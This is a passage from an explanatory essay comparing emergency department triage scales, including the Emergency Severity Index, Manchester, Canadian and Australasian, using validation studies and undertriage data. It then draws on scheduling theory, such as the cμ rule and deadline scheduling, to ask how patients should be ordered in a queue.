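*Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* reports that more than half of American emergency visits are assigned to level 3. In São Paulo the share was 61 per cent. *The association between urgency level and hospital admission, mortality and resource utilization* (2025) compares three triage systems and finds the same concentration in the use of tests. Patients in the "urgent" group accounted for 73 per cent of all blood tests in hospitals that used the index, compared with 56 per cent in hospitals that used the Manchester system. Patients in the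 lowest group used fewer resources under the index than under either of the other systems. The index is evidently good at identifying simple cases, but it leaves a large and varied group of patients at level 3.

Hocker, Gerardo and colleagues (2018), in *NHAMCS Validation of Emergency Severity Index as an Indicator of Emergency Department Resource Utilization*, examined what happens to this group. They used a national survey that sorts American emergency visits into five levels mirroring the index. These are their estimates for 2011.

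| Level | Share of visits | Average wait | Average number of diagnostic tests | Admitted to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 32% |
| 2 | 10.7% | 40 minutes | 5.6 | 32% |
| 3 | 42.3% | 52 minutes | 4.2 | 16% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 51 minutes | 1.6 | 3% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 42 minutes | 1.3 | 4% |

Hospitals admitted level 3 patients about five times as often as level 4 patients, yet the two groups waited equally long. Level 5 patients waited less than either. Hocker and colleagues suggest that level 3 patients wait because they are often too complicated for the fast track, which takes level 4 and 5 patients, but not sick enough to compete with level 1 and 2 patients for a bed in the main department.

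Some level 3 patients are in danger while they wait. The estimates imply that about 37,000 patients died in the department at level 3, compared with about 27,000 at level 2. Level 3 had roughly four times as many patients, so the risk to each was lower, and the survey recorded too few deaths for these numbers to be precise.

The index does not rank patients within level 3. The man with possible appendicitis, the woman with a possible blood clot and a patient who has had dull abdominal pain for three weeks all tie. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality relies on judgement to decide who goes first. For example, it places an older patient with a suspected broken hip at level 3, but says the nurse would probably give this patient a bed before others at the same level.

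Hocker and colleagues favour changing how departments are organised. Some hospitals have created a "middle track" for level 3 patients or put a physician at triage to order tests while patients wait. Hocker and colleagues also suggest treating level 2 and 3 patients in the same area, since they need similar amounts of testing. The data cannot show how much of the problem comes from the index, because the survey did not establish that every hospital used it.

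### Should more tests mean a higher priority?

The main objection to the resource step is that triage should rank patients by how much waiting will harm them, not by what staff will do. A patient with three weeks of dull pain who needs several tests is at level 3. Someone who has just dropped a heavy metal object on a toe has a pain score of 10 but needs only an X-ray, so the agency puts that patient at level 4. Each hour of waiting probably does more harm to the second patient, at least until the pain eases.

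Defenders of the index can reply that the nurse should relieve the pain at triage, and that the two patients would normally be in different queues. Both replies are reasonable for a large hospital with standing orders for painkillers and a fast track, but less convincing for a small hospital at night with one doctor and one queue.

A more general defence of counting resources is that nurses do it only after looking for danger. If every remaining patient can safely wait, their order matters less, and the hospital can use the levels to run the department efficiently. This defence works well for levels 4 and 5, where patients rarely need admission. It is weaker for level 3, because the search for danger is unreliable. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research in which nurses were accurate only about 43 per cent of the time at the second decision, which separates level 2 from levels 3 to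 5. Some patients who should be at level 2 will therefore end up at level 3, though the resource count keeps most of them out of levels 4 and 5.

That is probably the best argument for letting expected work raise a patient's level, but the evidence for it is indirect. Patients who need more resources are admitted and die at higher rates, which shows that they are more severely ill on average, but not that the same wait does them more harm. To test this, researchers would need to compare how level 3 and level 4 patients fare after similar delays, which none of the studies above did.

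The index also depends heavily on nurses' judgement. Reported agreement between raters ranges from a kappa of 0.46 to 0.91, according to *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index*. The resource step requires some of this judgement, because a nurse has to know what doctors usually order. Estimating a safe waiting time also takes judgement, however, and the estimate is harder to check. A hospital can compare a resource prediction with the patient's record the next day, but nobody knows what would have happened after a different wait.

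A hospital could keep the resource estimate without using it to set priority. The nurse would record one number for how soon the patient needs care and a separate code for the treatment area, much as the Manchester system separates clinical priority from management. Extra tests would then no longer, oddly, make a patient more urgent, but triage would have an added step and stable patients would have to be ranked another way. Wuerz and Eitel's single number is quicker, and nurses at the first two hospitals to use the index found it easier and more useful than the three-level scales it replaced.

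## What happens when the scales are compared on patients

Under the scales' published rules, the same five patients would get the levels below. Manchester colours are shown as numbers, so orange is 2, and pain scores are out of 10. An asterisk marks a level that a nurse would need some judgement to assign.

| Patient | Australasian | Manchester | Canadian | Emergency Severity Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
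| Suspected testicular torsion, pain score 9 | 2 | 2 | 2* | 2 |
| Stable after a high-speed crash | 3 | 2* | 2 | 2* |
| Lower right abdominal pain since morning, score 6, normal vital signs | 3* | 3 | 3 | 3* |
| Displaced wrist fracture, score 8, normal feeling and blood supply in the hand | 3* | 2 | 3 | 3* |
| Prescription refill, no symptoms | 5 | 5* | 5 | 5 |

The scales agree on three patients and are one level apart on the other two.

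The scales differ on the crash because they give different weight to an injury that nobody can see yet. ACEM puts trauma with a high-risk history but no other high-risk features in category 3, so a patient who looks well may wait 30 minutes. In Canada, the crash alone is enough for level 2. The Manchester chart for major trauma also ranks a dangerous mechanism at orange, but a nurse who chose the neck pain chart might assign another level. Under the Emergency Severity Index, a nurse who did not think the situation was high-risk would probably choose level 3, because the patient is likely to need blood tests and scans.

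The scales disagree about the fracture because they treat pain differently. Severe pain is orange on any Manchester chart, but the Canadian scale treats a broken wrist as peripheral pain and rates it no more urgent than level 3. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Pain levels and triage categories* puts "very severe" pain in category 2 and "moderately severe" pain in category 3, and a score of 8 could be described either way. Under the index, the nurse may consider level 2 for the pain, but would more likely count an X-ray and a procedure under sedation as resources and choose level 3.

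The agreement on abdominal pain depends on the patient's pain score. Three of the scales give level 3 mainly because of that score, while the index gives it because of the tests a doctor will probably order. If the patient scored the pain at 2, the Manchester and Canadian levels would fall to 4. The Australian level could fall to 5, since the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Australasian Triage Scale* (2024) lists "minimal pain with no high‑risk features" at that level. The index would still give level 3, because the doctor would still want to rule out appendicitis. At a score of 9, the other three scales would give level 2, and the index would stay at 3 unless the nurse decided to raise it.

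The patient who needs a prescription refill is easy to rank because severity, urgency and resource need are all low, unless the missing drug is something like insulin. A nurse using the Manchester scale has to pick a chart that barely fits and then find that none of its discriminators applies.

All four scales put torsion at level 2, but for different reasons. ACEM lists it by name, and the index treats it as a high-risk situation because surgery is time-sensitive. The Manchester and Canadian levels in the table are based on severe pain. By the Canadian pain table alone, a pain score of 6 would give level 3, and so would a score of 9 if the nurse classed the pain as peripheral. Southern Health's *Delay in Testicular Torsion Diagnosis*, a Canadian safety alert, describes an adolescent who came to an emergency department with testicular pain after an injury. Staff blamed the injury and did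 not consider torsion. An ultrasound several hours later showed torsion, and surgeons then planned to remove the testicle. The alert recommends training triage staff in the risk factors and assigning a higher triage level.

### Why urgency is hard to measure

Unusually, doctors know roughly how the harm from torsion grows with delay. Surgeons save 90 to 100 per cent of testicles within six hours, about half at 12 hours and fewer than 10 per cent after 24, according to *Testicular torsion*, a page from the British Association of Urological Surgeons. A researcher could use figures like these to check directly whether a triage level is right. A single level also leaves out the time since the pain began. A patient who arrives after five hours has much less time left than one who arrives after one hour, yet both are at level 2.

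Most complaints have no such curve. Abdominal pain, for example, might be appendicitis or constipation. *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care* reports that deaths among children are too rare to use as a test, and that differences in illness are hard to relate to waiting time.

Researchers therefore compare triage levels with a reference standard, a measurable quantity that should correlate with urgency. Kuriyama, Urushidani and Nakayama (2017), in *Five-level emergency triage systems*, found 57 validation studies of 14 five-level systems. Of these, 48 used something measured in the emergency department as the standard, and 13 used something measured after admission to hospital. Only 12 checked the levels against objective criteria for urgency. Kuriyama and colleagues conclude that researchers either invented their own standard or combined measures of severity and resource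 use.

*Performance of triage systems in emergency care* (Zachariasse, van der Hagen and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 66 studies of 33 triage systems and found that most of the studies used more than one standard. Each standard favours some criteria over others, and for each it is easy to think of a patient it would misclassify.

| Reference standard | Studies | Criterion it favours | A patient it misjudges |
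|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission | 47 | Severity and resource need | Displaced fracture, set under sedation and sent home |
| Length of stay in the department | 27 | Resource need | Critically ill patient who leaves for intensive care within the hour |
| Resource use, by the index's list | 14 | Resource need | Three weeks of dull abdominal pain |
| Intensive care | 13 | Severity | Testicular torsion |
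| Death in the department | 12 | Severity | Severe allergic reaction, treated in time |
| Expert opinion | 9 | Whichever the experts have in mind | Depends on the panel |
| Cost | 8 | Resource need | Older patient with a broken limb who needs several therapists |

The patient with the allergic reaction illustrates a general problem with judging triage by outcomes. If a nurse spots the danger and someone injects adrenaline, the patient goes home that evening. Judged by death, intensive care or even admission, the nurse then appears to have overtriaged a low-urgency patient. A bad outcome can also follow prompt treatment, as it does for many patients in cardiac arrest. Urgency depends on how the outcome would change with a different wait, but hospitals record only what happened after the wait each patient had.

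Some studies instead use as their standard whether the patient needed a lifesaving intervention soon after arrival. That seems closer to urgency than the standards in the table, and it would classify the allergic reaction correctly. But it covers only threats to life, so it misses torsion and severe pain. The assigned triage level also has some effect on this measure, because a patient at level 1 has a team at the bedside and is more likely to get the intervention early.

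An expert panel can at least ask how long each patient could have waited. But the paediatric study based its standard partly on expert opinion, which it describes as a low grade of evidence. The standard also used information from the end of the consultation, when a child's condition may already have changed. *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care*, a later study, aimed to use a standard that was independent of triage, "correlated to severity of illness" and suitable for a wide range of problems. That is better than using admission figures, but it still tests whether the Manchester system finds severe illness, which is only part of the system's purpose.

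Resource use is a partly circular standard for judging the Emergency Severity Index, as it was in the first study by Wuerz and colleagues, because nurses predict resource use to assign levels 3 to 5. Comparing scales by resource use therefore favors the index. Comparing them by hospital admission probably does too, though less, since admitted patients tend to have needed several tests.

### Trials of two scales on the same patients

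Zachariasse and colleagues found only 13 studies that directly compared two or more systems. Most compared an established five-level scale with a local one that had three or four levels, and the five-level scale usually did better. Fewer studies compare the four main scales with each other.

The best-known comparison is Storm-Versloot, Ubbink and colleagues' *Comparison of an informally structured triage system, the emergency severity index* (2011). Six trained nurses in the Netherlands triaged 900 patients with the Emergency Severity Index, the Manchester system and an informal local system. An expert panel then judged the 421 patients whom only emergency physicians had treated. By the panel's standard, nurses undertriaged 20 per cent of patients with the index and 11 per cent with the Manchester system.

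Most of the gap in undertriage between the index and the Manchester system came from the line between the two least urgent levels, which the index draws by whether a patient needs one resource or none. When the researchers merged levels 4 and 5, undertriage under the index fell to 14 per cent, while the Manchester figure stayed at 11. Getting that line wrong does little harm, so the gap is weaker evidence for ranking by signs and symptoms than its size suggests. The informal system had the lowest undertriage, at 8 per cent after the merger. Zachariasse and colleagues add that the Manchester system overtriaged more patients than the index, so some of its advantage in safety came from being more cautious. Storm-Versloot and colleagues concluded that all three systems appeared equally valid, but recommended a formal one because others can check its decisions.

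*Predictive validity comparison of two five-level triage acuity scales* (Worster, Fernandes and colleagues, 2007) compared the index with the Canadian scale in a random sample of 486 patients from two emergency departments. The strongest correlation was between the index and the use of diagnostic tests, at −0.54 (negative because level 1 is the most urgent). The weakest was between the Canadian scale and death in hospital, at −0.16, but this is weaker evidence against the scale than it seems, because any scale would correlate weakly with an outcome as rare as death. The researchers found no significant difference between the two scales on any outcome and called both at best moderate predictors.

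Van der Wulp (2010) made a larger comparison in a doctoral thesis, *Reliability and validity of emergency department triage systems*, using the records of about 38,000 patients triaged with the index and 34,000 triaged with the Manchester system. The index was more closely related to hospital admission than the Manchester system was. Under both systems, patients at the more urgent levels were more likely to die in the department. However, the two systems were used on different patients in different hospitals, and using admission as the standard favours the index.

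The thesis also found a small group of patients whom the index handles badly. They needed none of the resources it counts, which points to level 5, but the hospital admitted them or sent them to an outpatient clinic. Most were elderly, had been referred, or had complications after an operation, wound problems or trouble with a plaster cast. The Manchester system depends heavily on pain, so it cannot work as designed if nurses don't assess pain. In practice, they did so for only about a third of the patients for whom the guidelines required it, partly because they were short of time and worried about overtriage.

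Only one study in the review by Zachariasse and colleagues compared all four scales, plus the hospital's own scale. It covered children at a single centre and used hospital admission as its standard. The index performed best, with an area under the curve of 0.78. This is the chance that a randomly chosen admitted child had a more urgent level than a randomly chosen child who was not admitted, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The Australasian scale had the highest specificity, at 94 per cent, so it rarely gave an urgent level to children who were not admitted.

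Zachariasse and colleagues advise caution with all of these results. In most direct comparisons, the same nurse applied both scales, or a second nurse knew the first result. A nurse who has just decided that a patient is in danger will probably assign a similar level with the other scale, which would make the scales look more alike than they are.

### Do nurses agree with one another?

Agreement between nurses is easier to measure than validity because it requires no reference standard. *Comparison of Reliability and Validity of the Chinese Four-Level and Three-District Triage* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reported a weighted kappa of 0.73 for twelve nurses who triaged 254 patients at a Chinese hospital using the Australasian scale. *Triage Performance in Emergency Medicine* (Hinson, Martinez and colleagues, 2019) reported that only 11 of 42 kappa values across the main scales were above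 0.8.

A weighted kappa gives partial credit when two nurses choose neighbouring levels. Van der Wulp argues that the usual weights give too much partial credit in triage, where a difference of one level can mean that a patient waits an hour for a doctor instead of minutes. With stricter weights, the measured reliability of triage systems fell substantially. Kappa also depends on how patients are spread across the levels, so values from a children's hospital and a trauma centre are not strictly comparable.

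High agreement would not show which criterion to use. Nurses could agree perfectly on which patients need two or more tests, but those patients might not be the ones who should be seen first.

### How often the scales miss seriously ill patients

Two large reviews were published in 2019, and neither found that one scale was best. Zachariasse and colleagues could compare only the Canadian, Manchester and American scales, because they had just three studies of the Australasian scale. They treated levels 1 and 2 as "high urgency". Depending on the study, nurses had rated 58 to 88 per cent of adults who went on to intensive care as high urgency, and 64 to 98 per cent of adults who went home as lower urgency. These ranges are wide within each scale and overlap heavily between scales. The hospital, the training and the mix of patients may matter as much as the choice of scale, though 44 of the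 66 studies had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. One of the reviewers, Kevin Mackway-Jones, had helped design the Manchester system, but the review does not favour it.

Hinson and colleagues found 182 eligible studies and compared 50 of them. Their results show which patients triage misses.

| Outcome or condition | Share of these patients placed at a high-acuity level |
|---|---|
| Death in the emergency department | Over 90% in 6 of 8 studies |
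| Lifesaving intervention | 77–98% |
| Intensive care | 58–100% |
| Major heart attack (ST-elevation) | 56–92% |
| Less obvious heart attack (non-ST-elevation) | 44–85% |
| Severe sepsis | 36–74% |
| Pulmonary embolism (clot in the lung) | 54% |

Nurses rarely miss patients who are about to die, but they miss many more of those with sepsis or a clot in the lung, who may look fairly well on arrival and become critically ill later. Across the studies, 3 to 45 per cent of the patients later admitted to hospital had been placed at level 4 or 5. The Canadian, Manchester and American scales performed similarly, which suggests that the difficulty of seeing hidden illness in a few minutes matters more than which scale the nurse uses.

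The largest study of errors is *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), which Relias Media described. It covers adult visits in California between 2016 and 2020, and its overtriage and undertriage rates add up to 32 per cent. The researchers wrote rules for deciding from the electronic record whether each patient had been given the right level. Clinicians checked 200 records by hand and agreed with the rules in 96 per cent of cases. The disagreements were mostly over factors such as pain and psychosocial problems, which the records capture poorly.

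The rules judge undertriage by danger and overtriage by workload. A level 3 patient counts as undertriaged if staff later gave a critical treatment, such as a breathing tube or certain powerful drugs. A patient at level 2 or 3 counts as overtriaged if staff used fewer than two types of resource. For example, the health worker with a needle-stick injury belongs at level 2 under the index, but would count as overtriaged after having a blood test and leaving with tablets, because that care counts as only one resource. The rules also leave out specialist consultations and simple procedures like stitches, because the records did not include them consistently. This must have raised the overtriage figure further.

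So the 32 per cent is not the share of patients whom nurses put in the wrong order. Sax and colleagues also counted errors likely to matter separately. They found "meaningful" undertriage in about 1 per cent of all visits and "meaningful" overtriage, in which a patient at level 2 or 3 needed no resources, in about 7 per cent.

The results for the sickest patients are more worrying because they do not depend on counting resources. Nurses had put 66 per cent of patients who needed a critical treatment at level 1 or 2. The study defined the most critically ill patients by events in the first hour, such as a lifesaving treatment or a move to intensive care. Of these patients, 39 per cent were at level 1, 47 per cent at level 2 and 14 per cent at levels 3 to 5. The study cannot fully separate triage errors from later deterioration. For example, one common reason for counting a level 3 patient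 as undertriaged was an injection of concentrated glucose, often in someone taking insulin or another drug that lowers blood sugar. Some of these patients may have been well when the nurse saw them.

After adjustment for other factors, Black patients were 18 per cent more likely than white patients to be undertriaged. Undertriage rates also varied threefold between hospitals using the same scale, which fits the wide ranges in the 2019 reviews.

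### The comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*The association between urgency level and hospital admission, mortality and resource utilization*, the newest large comparison, seems to contradict the reviews. It covers 696,518 Dutch emergency visits and concludes that the Emergency Severity Index may separate high from low urgency better than the Manchester system or the six-level Netherlands Triage Standard. Its abstract gives mortality in the least urgent group as 0.8 per cent for the Emergency Severity Index, 6.3 per cent for Manchester and 12.4 per cent for the Netherlands standard.

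Those figures are shares of all the deaths in hospital under each scale, not death rates. The study's least urgent group combines the two lowest levels, and a scale that puts more patients in that group will tend to have more of its deaths there too. The study's counts allow a fairer comparison.

| | Emergency Severity Index | Manchester | Netherlands Triage Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients in the least urgent group | 13% | 29% | 39% |
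| Share of all in-hospital deaths in that group | 0.8% | 6.3% | 12.4% |
| In-hospital deaths per 1,000 patients in that group | 1.2 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Patients in that group admitted or transferred | 7% | 20% | 27% |
| Share of patients in the middle group | 69% | 50% | 35% |

The index still has the safest bottom group, about three times as safe as Manchester's, partly because it assigns fewer patients to that group. More than two thirds of its patients are in the middle group, which it does not rank any further. A department could make its bottom level even safer by moving almost everyone out of it, but no patient would be seen sooner.

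The better scale at the top two levels depends on the outcome, and none of the gaps is large. The index placed 62 per cent of patients who died after admission in those levels, and Manchester placed 60 per cent. Manchester's top two levels included more of the patients who died in the emergency department (94 per cent against 89) and more of those who needed intensive, cardiac or medium care (66 per cent against 60). Only one hospital in the study, with two emergency departments, used the index, so the index's results may reflect that hospital's nurses and patients as much as the scale.

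In *Comment on van Wegen et al*, Mirhaghi (2025) warns that the index's advantage over other scales does not prove that it works well. He thinks the worst errors involve acute complaints such as chest pain, which a nurse can hardly assess without an electrocardiogram and a blood test for heart damage. He would bring such tests into the triage room, which would help under any of the scales.

*Triage and hospitalization outcomes in the geriatric population of an emergency department* (Ingielewicz, Szarafińska and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of comparing different hospitals by studying one Polish department. Each of the 1,063 adults received both a Manchester level and an index level from the same nurse or paramedic. Among the 475 patients aged 65 or over, the index put 83 per cent at level 3, while the Manchester system put 48 per cent at level 3 and 44 per cent at level 4.

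The researchers conclude that the index discriminates better than the Manchester system. Each step towards a less urgent level was associated with 57 per cent lower odds of a critical event under the index and 49 per cent lower odds under the Manchester system. But the margins of error overlap, and the steps on the two scales differ in size. Among these older patients, hospital admission rates varied little by level on either scale. Under the index, the hospital admitted 42 per cent of those at level 3, 36 per cent at level 4 and 44 per cent at level 5, and the Manchester rates varied just as little. The study also left out patients who went straight to a heart attack or stroke pathway, which removed some of the clearest emergencies. It better supports its finding that both scales perform poorly in older people, who often arrive with vague complaints such as weakness.

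Work from 2026 has not shown any scale to be clearly better than the others. In their ten-year study of the Manchester system in Bonn, Gräff and colleagues report an area under the curve between 0.72 and 0.76 for hospital admission and between 0.83 and 0.86 for intensive care, with little change from year to year. The system evidently identifies severe illness better than it predicts admission, as one would hope of a scale built on danger signs, but the study did not compare it with another scale. Zaloznik Djordjevic and colleagues advise hospitals to choose a scale according to local needs, patients, resources and staff expertise. *Adult Triage in the Emergency Department*, a 2025 paper proposing a new system, likewise reports no clear advantage for any of the four scales, and finds them least precise at levels 3 and 4.

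### Whether any criterion gives better outcomes

None of these studies shows whether patients do better when nurses rank them by severity, safe waiting time or resource need. Zachariasse and colleagues know of no controlled trial of how triage affects patients' outcomes, let alone one that compares criteria. Sax and colleagues did not measure outcomes, although they cite research linking long waits to more deaths. That research supports shortening waits, but it does not test which patients should wait.

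Giving each patient a level on both scales cannot answer the question either. In the Polish study, only the Manchester level affected care, so the study could test which level better predicted illness but not what would have happened if the index had set the order of the queue.

In a proper test, departments would switch between scales for weeks at a time, and researchers would compare the harm that delay can cause, such as deaths, lost testicles and hours of untreated pain. On average in the review, about 0.2 per cent of adults died in the emergency department. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-tenth fall in that rate, researchers would need roughly 740,000 patients under each scale, and more once they allowed for differences between departments. Pain and time-critical injuries are common enough for a smaller trial, but researchers who counted pain would already have taken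 a side on what triage is for. The closest existing test of the criteria themselves is the simulation in *A New Triage System for Emergency Departments*, whose results favoured adding complexity to urgency.

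## How harm, deadline and service time combine in a queue

No trial has shown which criterion leaves patients better off. But if we specify how harm grows during a wait and how long each case takes, we can often use scheduling theory to find the order that causes the least total harm. The theory was developed as much for factories and computers as for hospitals, so its terms are general. A "job" is anything that waits, and a "server" is whoever or whatever deals with the jobs, usually one at a time. In an emergency department, the server is typically a doctor.

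### Harm that grows at a steady rate

In the simplest case, there is one server and each job's harm grows by a fixed amount per minute, called its cost of delay. Suppose A and B are adjacent jobs in the queue, with costs of delay *a* and *b* and service times of *s* and *t* minutes, respectively.

If A goes first, B waits an extra *s* minutes, which adds *b* × *s* of harm. If B goes first, A waits an extra *t* minutes, which adds *a* × *t*. Everyone else waits equally long either way, because the pair takes *s* + *t* minutes in both orders. So A should go first if

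*a* × *t* > *b* × *s*, or equivalently *a* / *s* > *b* / *t*.

Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order by this test reduces the total harm. Once no such swap remains, the queue is sorted from highest to lowest by harm per minute of delay divided by service time, and no other order results in less total harm. Theorists call this the cμ rule (pronounced "c-mu"), where c is the harm per minute of delay and μ is the service rate, or one divided by the service time.

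For example, suppose A's harm grows by 6 units a minute and B's by 3, and A takes 30 minutes and B takes 10. Seeing A first adds 90 units to B's harm, while seeing B first adds only 60 to A's. The rule puts B first, even though A is twice as urgent, because B's harm per minute divided by its service time (3 / 10) is higher than A's (6 / 30).

Van Mieghem (1994), in *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs*, traces the rule to Smith, who suggested it for a fixed list of jobs, and to Cox and Smith, who proved it for a queue in which new jobs arrive at random. In such a queue, the scheduler needs only the average service time for each class of job, and even these averages can be unknown at the start. *On Learning the cμ Rule in Single and Parallel Server Networks* (2018) covers a single server that estimates service rates from the jobs it has completed. After a while the server makes the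 same choices as one that knew the rates from the beginning, so the total loss from having to learn the rates stays below a fixed amount, however long the queue runs. According to the same paper, when several servers have different skills, some queues can grow without limit if each server simply picks the job with the highest index for itself.

Under the rule, severity raises priority only if it makes each minute of waiting more harmful, so a comfortable patient with terminal cancer gets a low priority.

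The rule also limits the Manchester manual's advice to see quick cases first on a night shift. A case that takes 5 minutes should go before one that takes 60, unless each minute of waiting harms the second patient more than 12 times as much. That could easily be true of a patient who might stop breathing.

### Should a long case move back or forward?

Other things being equal, the cμ rule moves long jobs back. The Emergency Severity Index does the reverse with stable patients.

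Military recommendations for mass casualties in the First World War held that even an urgent case might have to wait if a dozen others could receive care in the same time. Keen wrote in 1917, "The greatest good of the greatest number must be the rule." *Complexity-Augmented Triage* (Saghafian, Hopp and colleagues, 2014) quotes the passage as an early argument for considering complexity.

The two approaches disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Service time in the cμ rule means time that the scarce server cannot spend on anyone else. A patient who waits two hours for a scan result occupies a bed for two hours but a doctor for perhaps ten minutes. If doctors are the bottleneck, a long list of tests does not by itself justify moving that patient back. It may even justify seeing the patient early, so that the scan can proceed while the doctor treats others. If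 beds are the bottleneck, the patient's service time includes the full two hours.

Waiting may also harm complex patients more than simple ones. If complex patients take twice as much of a doctor's time, the cμ rule still puts them first as long as each minute of waiting does them more than twice the harm it does simple patients. That is plausible, because complex patients are more severely ill on average, but the studies of the index did not test it.

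The index's order therefore makes sense where needing extra tests is a sign of danger, where early tests save time later, or where level 3 and level 4 patients go to different areas and hardly compete. It makes much less sense in a single queue when two patients are equally safe and one will take three times as long to treat.

### Meeting deadlines

For many jobs, the harm from waiting doesn't build up at the constant rate used in the cμ rule. A request can wait an hour without harm and then become worthless.

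Earliest-deadline-first, the standard rule for scheduling jobs with deadlines, serves the job with the nearest deadline first. *Value vs. Deadline Scheduling in Overload Conditions* (Buttazzo, Spuri and Sensini, 1995) explains that the rule is optimal for a computer processor in the sense that if it cannot finish every task by its deadline, no other priority order can.

Suppose three requests are waiting for one server, who cannot interrupt a request after starting it. A request is lost if the server has not started it by its deadline.

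| Request | Loss if missed | Deadline for starting | Service time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 120 minutes | 40 minutes |
| B | 30 | 4 minutes | 15 minutes |
| C | 10 | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |

In deadline order, the server starts B at once, C after 15 minutes and A after 20, so nothing is lost. Ranking by severity puts A first, even though A can wait two hours. B's deadline passes while the server is busy with A, for a loss of 30, but C can still start in time, after 40 minutes. Taking the shortest request first also loses B, which can't wait even the five minutes that C takes. Dividing each loss by the service time, an approach similar to the cμ rule, gives A 2.5 and the other two 2 each, so A goes first and B is lost again.

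Now change A's deadline to 10 minutes and leave everything else alone.

| Rule | Loss with A's deadline at 120 minutes | Loss with A's deadline at 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest deadline first | 0 | 100 |
| Largest loss first | 30 | 30 |
| Shortest first | 30 | 30 |
| Largest loss per minute of service first | 30 | 30 |

Deadline order still starts with B, and the server finishes B five minutes after A's deadline. This saves 30 and loses 100. No order could have saved both requests, because A and B each take longer than the other can wait. A rule based only on deadlines doesn't take into account which request is worth more.

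Triage limits set when care must start, whereas the guarantee for deadline order concerns when a job must finish. Suppose X must start within 10 minutes and takes 20, while Y must start within 11 minutes and takes 5. Serving X first because its limit is earlier makes Y late, but both start in time if Y goes first. Sorting by each job's limit plus its service time gives the right order, since the total is 16 minutes for Y and 30 for X. Service time therefore matters even when the only goal is to start jobs on time. In the three-request example, both ways of sorting happen to give the same order.

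### What happens to deadline order under overload

When there is more work than the server can finish in time, deadline order can make many tasks late, not just one valuable task. Suppose four tasks take 10 minutes each and are due after 10, 19, 29 and 39 minutes. In deadline order, the first finishes on time and the other three each finish one minute late. If the server had skipped the second task, the other three would have been on time. Buttazzo and colleagues call this the domino effect, in which each late task makes the next one late.

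Buttazzo and colleagues used simulations to compare four ways of setting priority among computer tasks: by deadline, by value, by value divided by the remaining computing time, and by an even mixture of deadline and value. Each run had 100 tasks with random arrival times, deadlines and values, and a task's value counted only if it finished by its deadline. At light loads deadline order did best, though the other three also achieved more than 95 per cent of the available value. Deadline order's performance collapsed once the work reached the processor's capacity, while the others declined gradually. Under heavy overload, the best results came from value divided by remaining time, which is the closest of the four to the cμ rule.

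The researchers then added an admission test, which rejected a new task if it was predicted to cause a missed deadline. With this test, deadline order was again the best of the four priority rules. A better version rejected the least valuable task whose removal would prevent the missed deadline, even if that wasn't the new task, and readmitted it if other tasks finished early. With this version the four rules performed similarly, though deadline order was usually slightly ahead. Much of the benefit evidently comes from choosing which tasks to reject, after which deadlines are a good guide to ordering the rest.

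In the second version of the three-request example, removing B would let the server handle A and C in time. The loss would then be 30, which is the least possible. Removing C would not help.

Baruah and colleagues proved that a scheduler without information about future arrivals cannot guarantee more than a quarter of the value achievable with perfect foresight (cited in Buttazzo and colleagues). The proof assumes harsh conditions, such as tasks that must start the moment they arrive, so real schedulers should usually do better.

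A hospital can call in another doctor or delay the patient whom waiting will hurt least, but it cannot reject a patient the way a processor rejects a task. The results still help explain why the Australian scale does not follow deadline order. That order might get every patient seen on time in a quiet department, but in an overloaded one, doctors would hurry to see category 5 patients at the two-hour mark while sicker patients waited.

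### Harm that accelerates

Many cases fall between steady harm and a hard deadline, with each minute of waiting doing more harm than the last. Van Mieghem's examples include perishable goods, aircraft waiting to land with limited fuel, and customers who are patient until the promised delivery date. Factories often rush orders that have waited too long, and Van Mieghem takes this as evidence that the cost of delaying an order rises as it waits.

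The generalised cμ rule handles such cases by recalculating the index as jobs age. Whenever the server is free, it divides each job's current cost of delay by its service time and serves the job with the highest result. Within a class of similar jobs, the oldest goes first.

Suppose one kind of patient has a constant cost of delay of 4 units a minute, while another kind's starts at 1 unit a minute and rises by 0.1 with every minute of waiting. If both take equally long to treat, the second kind has lower priority at first, equal priority after 30 minutes and higher priority after that. If the second kind takes half as long to treat, it reaches equal priority after 10 minutes.

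Van Mieghem proved that this rule comes close to the lowest possible total cost when the server is near full capacity, provided that the cost of delay never falls as a job ages. The result also holds for several identical servers, and the rule needs no forecast of arrivals. Van Mieghem argues that scheduling matters most near full capacity, which is reasonable for a crowded emergency department.

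The condition that the rate of harm never falls during the wait excludes patients whose harm eventually levels off, such as the one with the dislocated knee. The three requests in the example are an extreme case, because all the harm occurs at the deadline and none before or after it. Just before B's deadline, its rate of harm is still zero, so the generalised rule gives no reason to handle B soon.

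The rule can also react too late when its condition does hold. *Improving Upon the generalized cμ rule* (Li, Gurushankar and colleagues, 2025) considers jobs for which delay does no harm until a deadline and a great deal per minute afterwards, competing with jobs for which delay does a small, constant harm per minute. The generalised rule gives the first kind priority only once they are late. Li and colleagues instead use the harm per minute that delay is expected to be causing at a random later moment. On average, that moment is one divided by the gap between the service rate and the arrival rate for that class of job, so the method looks further ahead when the class is busier.

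Suppose late jobs cause 10 units of harm a minute, ordinary jobs cause 1, and both take 10 minutes on average. If a job with a deadline arrives every 20 minutes, the formula's look-ahead averages 20 minutes, and such a job gets priority about 46 minutes before its deadline. If one arrives every 12.5 minutes, the average look-ahead rises to 50 minutes, and priority begins about 115 minutes before the deadline. Priority begins earlier because more jobs with deadlines will probably be waiting by then.

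Li and colleagues ran hundreds of simulations with different costs, job lengths and loads, and their rule was the best or tied for the best in all of them. In one of the deadline cases, it only matched a simple rule that always put the deadline jobs first. They have not proved that their rule is optimal, and they assume a single server who can interrupt a job at any time, which doctors seldom do. Still, their result changes the advice for jobs with deadlines, because a scheduler who waits until such a job is costly to delay has often waited too long.

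### Priority that builds up during the wait

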